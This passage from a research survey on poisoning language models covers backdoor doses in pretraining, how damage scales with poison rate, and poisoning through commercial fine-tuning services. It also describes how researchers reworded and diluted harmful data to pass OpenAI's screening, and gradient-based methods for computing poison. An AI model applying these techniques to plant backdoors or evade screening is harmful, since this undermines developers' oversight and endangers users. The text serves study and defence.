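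| stays at 0.00016% of the tokens | 250 | about 15,000 |
| stays at 0.1% of the tokens | about 155,000 | about 9.5 million |

The first row is what Souly and colleagues found, but their pretraining runs used at most 40 tokens per parameter. The square-root row only illustrates how a trend too slight to notice over a fourfold range could matter over a sixtyfold one. The third row assumes that extra clean text dilutes the poison proportionally from here on. Even then, the attacker would need thousands of documents, not millions, unless the long gaps between poisoned documents stopped the model from learning the backdoor at all.

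The only test of backdoors in models trained on a relevant amount of data comes from a French project, *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a family of French and English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They put harmless backdoors into the pretraining data so that other researchers could study them. One trigger switches the model from English to French and another from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, spread throughout pretraining, and the models saw each sample once.

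They then tested the finished models on 1,000 web documents from a later crawl, with the triggers inserted. The figures for training tokens and tokens per parameter below are worked out from the poison rates in the paper. (The paper labels those rates as percentages, but they match the number of samples only if they are fractions, so the 8-billion model's figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ means 0.0025%.)

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Poison rate, both triggers | Switched to French | Switched to German |
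|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | about 2,000 | 0.0033% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | about 500 | 0.0025% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | about 80 | 0.005% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Heavy training on clean text does not make a model immune to poisoning. A model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, still learned both backdoors at a poison rate 20 to 40 times lower than the traditional 0.1%. This rules out the last row of the earlier table, at least for a payload like this one.

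The result from Godey and colleagues doesn't show which of the other rows is right. They used about a hundred times as many poisoned samples per trigger as the 250 that sufficed in the smaller study, and they didn't try a lower dose. At that dose, the samples for each trigger appeared once every 80 to 160 million tokens, which is more often than the 250 documents appeared in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so an attack that depended on the rate would have worked here too. Repeating the training run with a few hundred samples would settle the question, but the cost of such a long run probably explains why nobody has done it.

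The figures also rise with model size, as Godey and colleagues point out. But the smallest model was trained on much more clean text per parameter than the other two, so either its size or its heavy training could explain its lower score. Comparing the two larger models is a little more informative. The 8-billion-parameter model had half the poison rate of the 24-billion one and scored almost the same, though both scores were so close to 100% that they could hardly have differed. The experiments are also not entirely independent of the earlier ones, since the poisoned data came from UK AISI through three researchers who co-wrote the 250-document study.

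### Evidence that dilution does matter

A study of memorization suggests the opposite. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied when language models memorize private or copyrighted text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both datasets, each between 1 and 256 times. The larger dataset was about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smaller model and 3.7 times for the larger one.

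The models memorized a text less well in the larger dataset, even though the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus, and they recommend dilution to protect sensitive information. They also inserted the texts only during certain phases of training in further runs, and found that a model can forget material that appears only early in training.

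This seems to contradict the near-constant count, since the two studies use similar numbers, up to 256 copies in one and 250 documents in the other. But the models had to learn different things. To reproduce a biography, a model has to store a particular string of names and dates, and similar names and dates in millions of other documents interfere with it. To learn the backdoor, it only has to associate gibberish with a trigger that appears in all 250 documents and almost never in clean text. It seems plausible that the backdoor is much harder to dilute, but nobody has tested this explanation by putting both kinds of text into the same training run. Until somebody does, the memorization results are a good reason not to be confident that the count stays nearly constant at 16 trillion tokens.

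They also give reason to doubt that the count will hold for other payloads. A payload made of specific content, such as a long web address or a detailed false story, has more in common with a biography than gibberish does. The agent study from October 2026 comes closest to testing this. In a single series of runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues got the payload on 20% of prompts (pass@32, after post-training) with a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, which is ten times the well-known 250. Post-training, rather than the pretraining dose, may explain some of the backdoor's weakness, and with one random seed the two lowest figures are too noisy to rank.

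The agent study and the reproduction in *TARE* are the main evidence from 2026 on the poison count in pretraining. Neither repeats the original design with models above 13 billion parameters, and neither contradicts the original result for gibberish payloads. The finding that the count stays flat as models grow is well supported in the range the original team measured, and a developer would be unwise to rely on clean data to dilute the poison in any setting. But the claim that "250 documents can backdoor a model of any size" is an extrapolation, and for a heavily trained model with a complicated payload, it goes far beyond the evidence.

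### Damage to general quality depends on the rate

The calculation is different for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, because the poison has to change how the model handles ordinary text, and all the clean data counteracts it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how the damage grows with the poison rate. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, using clean data for one version of each and different proportions of poison for the others. The poison took familiar forms, with triggers followed by gibberish or French, but they tested the models on clean text without triggers.

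They define the damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

so Δ = 0.05 means that perplexity on clean text is 5% higher. If ε is the poison rate, the results approximately follow Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a are numbers fitted to the data. The exponent a says how quickly the damage disappears as the poison gets rarer. If a is 2, cutting the poison rate tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold. If a is 1.5, the damage falls about 32-fold, and if a is 1, tenfold.

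A simple argument says that a ought to be 2. Imagine a model with one parameter, θ, whose error on clean text is lowest at θ₀. Close to that point the error looks like the bottom of a bowl, and is about ½h(θ − θ₀)² above its minimum, where h measures how steeply the bowl curves. Now make a small fraction ε of the data poison, and let g be the slope of the poison's own error curve at θ₀. Training settles where the two slopes cancel:

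h(θ − θ₀) + εg ≈ 0, so θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/h.

The parameter moves in proportion to ε. Because the bottom of the bowl is flat, a small move barely raises the error. Putting the shift into the error formula gives extra damage of ½g²ε²/h, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove the equivalent for any number of parameters, if the error curves are smooth (strictly, analytic, meaning that a power series describes them) and the bowl curves upwards in every direction. Under those conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear, and the first is generally ε².

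The exponents the researchers measured are not whole numbers, so they conclude that at least one of the conditions must fail in real language models. The formula above, −εg/h, shows where this could happen. In a direction where h is close to zero, even a little poison can move the parameters a long way. The argument still holds if a model has a few of these nearly flat directions, but the power series breaks down if it has a "heavy tail" of them, meaning that directions become rarer only slowly as they get flatter. The researchers found evidence of such a tail in a model with 168 million parameters.

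Training time matters in this account because a model learns slowly along flat directions. With longer training, the remaining error on clean data falls as T^−β, where T is the training time, but the poison also has time to act along ever flatter directions, so its influence grows as εT^γ. When the two are similar in size, the damage scales as ε^a, where a = 2β/(β + γ). With β = 3 and γ = 1, for example, a is 1.5. As β gets very large, which corresponds to having no heavy tail, a approaches 2.

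An exponent below 2 means that a small amount of poison does more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Filtering out 90% of the poison would then reduce the harm by less than the hundredfold that the theory predicts.

There are good reasons not to rely on any particular value of the exponent, though. The fitted value changes as training goes on and as models get larger, so a measurement on a small model can't simply be carried over to a large one. Applying the heavy-tail argument to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues describe as unproven, including that training lasts about as long as the theory requires. The apparent fractional power could also come from stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum. This adds a term proportional to ε, and the sum of an ε term and an ε² term can look much like a fractional power over a limited range of rates.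 The researchers consider this extra term and argue that it can't explain the results for their larger models.

One result from the theory is relevant to heavily trained models. In a simplified regression problem that can be solved exactly, the exponent depends on how much data there is per parameter. When data are scarce, a parameter affected by a poisoned example has too few clean examples to offset it, whereas with plentiful data every parameter is trained on both kinds and the clean examples mostly outweigh the poisoned ones. In one typical setting, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so rare poison does relatively less damage when there is plenty of clean text. A larger dataset may therefore be a real defence against damage to general quality.

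The same poisoned documents can thus plant a backdoor according to their number and degrade ordinary performance according to their share of the data. At 0.00016% of the data, general damage would be about 1/600 of what it is at 0.1% if a were 1, and less if a were higher, so an attacker with 250 documents is unlikely to make the model visibly worse. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with a clean one on eight standard tests, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point.

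Shifting a model's opinions seems to be more like degrading its general quality than like planting a backdoor, as one would expect if the poison has to compete with other text on the same subject. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, Graf and colleagues found that a poison rate of 0.001% raised the preference for the favoured company or product by 3 percentage points before any post-training, 0.01% raised it by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. The effect grew gradually as the poison rate rose, with no sudden threshold, and at a given rate it was about the same in models up to 1.3 billion parameters. If the effect really does depend on the rate, then in a model trained on 16 trillion tokens even the 3-point shift would take 160 million tokens of propaganda, nearly 400 times as much text as the gibberish backdoor needed.

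## Poisoning the fine-tuning of commercial and very large models

Hardly anyone outside a few companies can afford to pretrain a model as large as those behind ChatGPT, but for several years OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of these models. A customer uploaded example conversations, and OpenAI trained a separate copy of the model on them and ran it for the customer. Researchers could therefore poison a commercial model without seeing its parameters, and most of what they know about poisoning models of this size comes from fine-tuning.

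Fine-tuning is cheap because the datasets are small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, describes an experiment on OpenAI's service in which ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the model's safety guardrails, at a cost of $0.20. This was misuse by a paying customer rather than a backdoor, since the model needed no trigger, but it shows how little data can change a commercial model's behaviour.

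### Larger models looked easier to poison

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test across model sizes in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned open models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten collections of sentiment and toxicity data. The trigger was a name, and the payload was to judge any text containing it as positive, even an insult or a threat.

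With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the name, across 13 tasks it had not seen in training. The smallest model misjudged fewer than half as many, and the 11-billion-parameter model misjudged about as many as the 3-billion one. Wan and colleagues explain that the 3-billion model's error rate was already close to 100%, which left the 11-billion model almost no room to do worse. The plateau is therefore not evidence that size stops mattering above 3 billion parameters. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

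The same team got the opposite result with a more ambitious attack that aimed to make the model fail at any task, from translating to summarizing, whenever the name appeared. The trigger lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average but the largest model's by only 25.0.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, called these findings mixed and noted that they came from three sizes of a single model family. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100) were poisoned, and each model went through its set five times. Because every model was trained on the same datasets, any differences between small and large models came from the models themselves, not from the amount of clean data.

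The team tried three payloads: answering harmful requests, speaking ill of a particular politician, and writing insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. Only the insecure code was a backdoor, because the other two needed no trigger. Another language model helped to score the answers, and the researchers measured how far each model's score had risen since before the fine-tuning. They then fitted the equation

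learned score = α + γ + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, α is a constant for each model family and γ is a constant for each poison rate. A positive β means that larger models picked up more of the payload. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Payload | Needs a trigger | β after five passes | Standard error | p-value |
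|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | No | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Bias against a politician | No | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | Yes | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The corresponding figures are 0.09 for bias and 0.06 for insecure code, on scales from −1 to 1. These effects are modest, and the one for insecure code, the only real backdoor, could be due to chance.

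In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the trend was reversed, and the larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they corrected for having singled out the most unusual family. They still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for bias, but at only 64% for insecure code. Without Gemma 2, the trend among the other families was statistically significant for all three payloads. That isn't very reassuring, because leaving out the exception is bound to make the rest look more consistent. The researchers suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, or that distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one) may have had some effect.

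They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Only GPT-4o mini, which is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned the code backdoor, and it did so to a moderate degree with the full 100 examples.

The code backdoor may have been harder to learn because the clean examples were also coding tasks, with a different year in the prompt and safe code in the answer. Thousands of these examples trained the model to write safe code in almost the same situation where the poisoned examples trained it to write insecure code. The attack is easier in most backdoor experiments because their clean data has little to do with the trigger.

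### A hundred times more clean data

Bowen and colleagues kept dataset size fixed, so their results can't show whether extra clean examples would dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues varied dataset size in their fine-tuning experiments, using 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

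A model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with something similar to the trigger. Fine-tuning also damaged the model's general ability, and its accuracy on one set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. The poison probably didn't cause this, because the accuracy of a copy fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the answer format, since the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

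They then repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, and also planted a backdoor that made the model answer in German. The German backdoor passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. A formula that fits these results closely is

attack success rate = (2/n)^(b^k), with b about 0.9,

where n is the total number of examples and k is the poison count. To keep the success rate constant as n grows, b^k × ln(n/2) has to stay constant, so k needs to grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so nobody should use this one to predict what happens with a billion examples.

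The learning rate mattered far more than the clean data. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and about 90 at the lowest. The harmful-request backdoor took more examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains the models.

The order of the data also mattered. Poison placed before all the ordinary examples mostly failed, because the training that followed weakened the backdoor. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but not when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero over the run, as it does in many developers' training. Poison scattered at random worked best. A contractor who supplies one batch of data can't choose where it goes, so they could need many more than 50 or 90 poisoned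 examples.

### A payload of one harmless word

In all the fine-tuning backdoors so far, the poisoned examples demonstrated the unwanted behaviour. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead used harmful requests that ended with a trigger word and were answered only with "Sure". Nothing in the training data showed the model how to continue. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 5 to 250 poisoned examples and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

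With more than about 50 poisoned examples, both models answered "Sure" to nearly every new harmful request that contained the trigger. They then gave a harmful answer in 60–80% of cases. The threshold was about the same for both models and at every dataset size. The smaller model's rate of harmful answers stayed below 15% when the trigger was absent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to output "Sure" after about 50 examples, but it stopped writing after that word, and almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues think its stronger safety training separates agreeing to a request from carrying it out. The model may instead have copied its training examples more exactly, since they all ended after "Sure". OpenAI's service chose its own learning rate, so the training differed as well as the model. Souly and colleagues did plant a harmful backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by including the harmful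 answers in the training examples.

### Whether larger models really learn faster

The usual explanation for the trend with size is that larger models need fewer examples to learn anything, including poisoned behaviour. Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer passes through the data fits this well. Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may also be easier to undo in larger models. They propose testing this by checking whether size matters more for learning harmful behaviour than harmless behaviour. The two explanations may both play a part, since the trend in their data was strongest for harmful requests, which safety training targets directly, but also appeared for opinions about a politician, where safety training probably matters less.

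Part of the trend could also come from how they measured harmfulness. Their score is higher when an answer is specific and convincing. If a small model and a large one both stop refusing after the same 50 examples, the large one will still score higher because it writes better answers. They chose this measure deliberately, since a more competent answer is more dangerous, but it mixes susceptibility to poison with general ability. Souly and colleagues raise this problem with harmfulness scores, and it is one reason they liked the language-switching payload, which a small model can produce about as well as a large one. Tan and colleagues, who only measured whether each answer was safe or unsafe, saw no clear difference between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

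Lowering the learning rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo more than quadrupled the number of poisoned examples needed. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for every open model, but developers often choose a lower one for larger models, which could cancel out a small advantage that size gives an attacker.

The experiments support the claim that larger models are no harder to poison through fine-tuning than smaller ones. Support for the claim that larger models are easier to poison is much weaker. The first claim holds, with exceptions such as Gemma 2, in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and researchers have since tested poison on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. The commercial results are harder to relate to model size because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the models.

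### A customer's copy and everyone else's model

When a researcher poisons GPT-4o through the fine-tuning service, only the researcher's copy changes, not the model that other ChatGPT users share. The experiments are still informative about the shared model, because they show that a model of that size and quality can learn new behaviour from a few dozen examples, and a company's own post-training also trains the model on examples. However, Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service trains only a small set of added parameters, while a company may train all of them.

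A bigger difference is that the customer's fine-tuning comes last. Inside a company, a poisoned batch of conversations would be mixed with many other examples, and preference training and reinforcement learning would usually follow. The experiments on customers' copies give only limited evidence about whether a backdoor would survive this process. Souly and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. But the examples taught the model the opposite of the payload, and a company that doesn't know about a backdoor may not include any such examples.

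Customers who fine-tune a model can also be victims of poisoning. A firm might train on its support chats or on news articles from the web, and strangers write some of that text. Bowen and colleagues designed their political-bias test around a case without an attacker, in which a company wants balanced news articles but accidentally collects a slanted set. The harm then falls on the people who use that firm's model.

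The most obvious people to poison a company's own post-training data are those it pays, such as the contractors, annotators and dataset providers that Tan and colleagues name. One person could write fifty to a hundred poisoned examples without much work, which is worrying. But contractors often work on one kind of task, and Wan and colleagues found that a backdoor has much less effect on other tasks when the poison is confined to a few. When they put 756 poisoned examples into just two training tasks, the trigger lowered scores on other tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. A contractor who writes only cookery questions might therefore plant a backdoor that works only on cookery questions.

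Attackers could also poison public datasets. According to Wan and colleagues, Google fine-tuned its FLAN-PaLM model on a mixture of more than a thousand open datasets, and anyone can contribute tasks to Super-NaturalInstructions, another well-known collection. Poison in a popular dataset could reach several companies at once, but anyone could inspect the dataset, whereas a contractor's work is private.

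Users also supply training data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website. A user controls the prompt but usually not the answer that the model learns to give, so planting a payload is harder. The closest experiment is a version of Wan and colleagues' attack in which every poisoned example had a correct label, as it would if the company's own staff had written the answers. With 100 poisoned examples, the models misjudged 55.6% of texts containing the trigger, compared with 92.8% when the attacker could write false labels. With 400 correctly labelled examples, the figure rose to 77.6%. This is a strong result for an attacker with so little control, but classifying texts as positive or negative is far simpler than what a chatbot does.

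None of these studies tested whether a real company's checks on its contractors, datasets and users would have caught the poison.

### What providers screen for

OpenAI added checks on customers' fine-tuning as it made better models available for it. Bowen and colleagues reconstructed this history, partly from their own fine-tuning attempts, because OpenAI had not published the details. GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, which opened in August 2023, seemed to have no special safeguards. When OpenAI opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected customers that November, it began scanning the training data for harmful examples, and researchers showed a way past the scan within about a month. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in July and August 2024, it also began testing each fine-tuned model.

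Bowen and colleagues submitted 24 poisoned datasets for these two newer models. The scan of the training data stopped only one, perhaps because a few bad examples among thousands fell below its threshold. The test of the finished model stopped 11 more, including every remaining attempt to make a model answer harmful requests. The other 12 got through, including all eight with the code backdoor. The checks also blocked three of six unpoisoned datasets.

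The researchers got past even OpenAI's successful blocks by slightly rewording the harmful examples and mixing them into a dataset that was 98% harmless. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests worded the same way before this training and 4% afterwards. One member of the team devised the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

OpenAI has since explained that it tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar system for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. The system scans the data before training and holds simulated conversations with the model afterwards, looking for violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. Neither company mentions looking for hidden triggers, and none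 of the listed categories covers insecure code.

Tan and colleagues argue that their attack would get past content filters because the answers in the poisoned examples are harmless. This is plausible, but they didn't really test it. The prompts were still harmful, and the only commercial model they used was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one that apparently had no special screening.

A better check might look at the data and the model together. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuning job and judges whether it was malicious. The agent caught 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent jobs. It caught some attacks that basic dataset screening missed, including ones that hid harmful content in a cipher. But attacks are presumably rare. If one job in a thousand were malicious, about 95% of the jobs the agent flagged would be innocent, so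 a provider would still need people to sort through them.

Stricter automatic blocking also annoys honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a dataset for its GPT-4.1 models that it had accepted for GPT-3.5, and gave no useful reason. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that an unchanged dataset failed safety tests it had previously passed. These are only complaints, but they fit Bowen and colleagues' impression that the checks were inconsistent.

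OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new job after 6 January 2027. The company also scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Closing the service stops customers from making harmful copies of new OpenAI models on its platform. It doesn't prevent poisoning by contractors or through public datasets, and it removes outside researchers' main tool for testing poisoning on the company's models.

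In June 2026, Microsoft still let customers fine-tune o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with another method, reinforcement learning. It offered the same for GPT-5 by invitation. The customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's answers, but no example answers for the model to copy, so the poisoning experiments described here would need changes to apply.

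## Computing poison with gradients, and whether it transfers to other models

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a payload and then produced examples of it by hand, from a template or with a language model. An attacker might instead optimize the text of the poison, much as training optimizes a model's parameters, usually by using gradients. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's error, and the gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Researchers have computed working poison this way for small models, but it is much less clear whether that poison also works on larger or different models.

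### One optimization problem inside another

Call the clean data D, the poison set P and the model's parameters θ. The developer trains the model on everything, which means finding

θ*(P) = the θ that minimizes L_train(D ∪ P; θ).

The attacker has a different loss, L_adv, which is low when the model shows the payload on a set of test prompts. The attacker's problem is to

choose P to minimize L_adv(θ*(P)).

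The second problem contains the first, so each time the attacker changes even a single word, they need a new oracle query, which requires a complete training run. They can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰³ different texts of 256 tokens.

A gradient would show the attacker which changes to the poison are worth making. But the poison can affect the parameters at every step of training, and the parameters after each step depend on those before it, so computing the gradient would require working backwards through the entire run. Each change to the poison would then require a new training run before the next gradient could be computed. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep neural networks in *Witches' Brew*, a study of image classifiers. The practical methods all replace the full training run with something that takes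 less compute.

### A single training step

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, replaced the run with one step,

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(D ∪ P; θ),

where η is the learning rate and ∇ means "gradient of". They then computed how L_adv(θ′) would change if the poison changed. Since θ′ already contains a gradient, this takes the gradient of a gradient, or a second-order gradient.

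An attacker can't adjust text slightly, as they could the pixels of an image, because there is no token one-hundredth of the way from "soup" to "bread". The team instead used the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, tested the best candidates and swapped in one token at a time. They also required the poison to share no tokens with the trigger, so that nobody could find it by searching the training data for the trigger.

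In one test, the team tried to make RoBERTa Base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, judge negative remarks about a film as positive when the trigger, the film's title, appeared. They fine-tuned the model on 67,439 examples. Fifty poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 49%, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

Other tasks were harder to poison. The team fine-tuned a small model on about 50,000 online comments. With 150 poisoned examples, nearly 20% of what it wrote about a certain phone was negative. In a German-to-English translation model with 160,239 training examples, 150 poisoned ones (some of them repeats) caused a chosen mistranslation in just over 40% of 36 test sentences. For translation, the team had to relax its rule and let the poison share one word with the trigger.

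Plain poison that included the trigger did much better. It succeeded every time with 50 examples in the film test and with more than 30 in the translation test. The gradient search therefore made the poison harder to find but no more powerful, and in the film test the concealment cut the success rate by about half.

An attacker doesn't know the victim model's parameters, so Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over different random batches of data and over several clean models, trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points in training. They always measured success on newly trained models with other seeds. Their results are good evidence that computed poison can transfer across seeds, but the victims had the same architecture as the models used to compute the poison. The researchers thought this reasonable because an attacker can often guess the architecture.

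### Matching a gradient

If the learning rate is small, the effect of one training step on the attacker's loss is roughly

L_adv(θ′) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η (g_adv · g_train),

where g_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss and g_train that of the training loss. The dot product in brackets is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, and then ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss too. So the attacker can skip the training step and look directly for poison whose gradient points the same way as g_adv.

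Geiping and colleagues built an attack on image classifiers around this idea. By their count, an earlier attack that simulated a few training steps at a time needed as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, while theirs needs one pretrained model and about one more pass. This made the attack practical on ImageNet, a large public image collection, where altering 0.1% of the images caused a newly trained classifier to mislabel a chosen picture.

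A model with two parameters shows how the matching works. Suppose the attacker's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and there are three candidate documents. The cosine in the last column is the dot product of the attacker's gradient and the document's gradient, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

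| Document | Its gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| B | (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on document A lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24, one on C lowers it by 0.05, and one on B leaves it unchanged. C is the best match by cosine, although A lowers the loss more in this step. Geiping and colleagues still chose the cosine because gradient lengths vary too much over a training run to match throughout. They found that matching the full vectors worked better for some small, thin networks.

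The same example shows how transfer can fail. Suppose the victim was trained from a different seed, and its gradient for the attacker's loss is (−4, 3) while its gradient for A is still (4, 3). The dot product is now −16 + 9 = −7, so training on A makes the attacker's loss slightly worse. In a real model, both gradients have millions or billions of entries and both differ from one model to the next, so only an experiment can show whether their dot product is still positive in the victim.

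### A secret that never appears in the data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to language model pretraining to help dataset owners detect unauthorized use of their data. The owner adds poison that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt, and can later check whether somebody's model has learned the secret. The secret never appears in the data, so a developer who stops the model from reciting its training text won't remove it.

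If s is the secret prompt, y the secret response and x the poison, the objective is to

choose x to maximize cos(∇[−log p(y | s)], ∇[−log p(x)]),

where p is the probability the model gives to a text. The first gradient is what the model would get from training on the secret directly. The second is what it gets from the poison.

To optimize x with gradients, the researchers temporarily allowed blends of tokens. They gave each position in the poison a probability for every token in the vocabulary, say 70% "soup" and 30% "bread". A language model first turns each token into a vector (its embedding), so they could feed it 0.7 times the vector for "soup" plus 0.3 times the vector for "bread". These probabilities can change smoothly. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to them in a way that imitates drawing a single token but still lets gradients pass through. At the end, the researchers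 drew real tokens from the optimized probabilities.

They made poison with surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then trained victims of the same sizes from new random starting points on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of those tokens were poison. In one comparison the share was 0.003%, or about 150,000 tokens out of 5 billion, which is less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained. (The paper gives different numbers and lengths of poisoned sequences in different places, so the share of tokens is the safer figure.)

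They measured success by checking whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely predictions, for example its top 20. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. From the number of hits they calculated a p-value, the chance that an unpoisoned model would do at least as well by luck. The p-value was as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for the 360-million-parameter model and 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest.

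These tiny p-values are strong evidence that the models learned the secrets to some extent, which is all a dataset owner needs, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. In the 360-million-parameter test, which used four secrets of one token each, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if all four responses are anywhere in the model's top 20, whereas an attacker would usually need the payload to be its first choice. Inserting the secrets openly into the training data taught them most effectively, and the plain method was also stronger in the work of Wallace and colleagues.

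### Estimating where training will end up

A gradient match describes the effect of one step. Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, estimate how an example changes the finished model. Suppose a developer gives one training example z a little extra weight, ε. As in the bowl argument of Halder and colleagues, the parameters then shift until the slopes cancel:

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

Here Δθ is the shift, and the Hessian matrix H replaces the single curvature h. The effect on the attacker's loss is about −ε (g_adv · H⁻¹∇L(z)), so an influence function is a dot product of gradients, corrected for curvature.

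The correction can change which document looks best. In the two-parameter example, suppose the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. The clean data then resist changes to the second parameter four times as strongly, so the same push moves it only a quarter as far. Document A scores 3×4 + (4×3)/4 = 15. Document B, which scored 0 under the plain dot product, now scores 3×8 − (4×6)/4 = 18 and is the best choice.

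H is impractically large for a real language model. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of H has about 280 trillion entries. An approximation called EK-FAC assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so it needs only two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and a list of corrections, about 50 million numbers in all.

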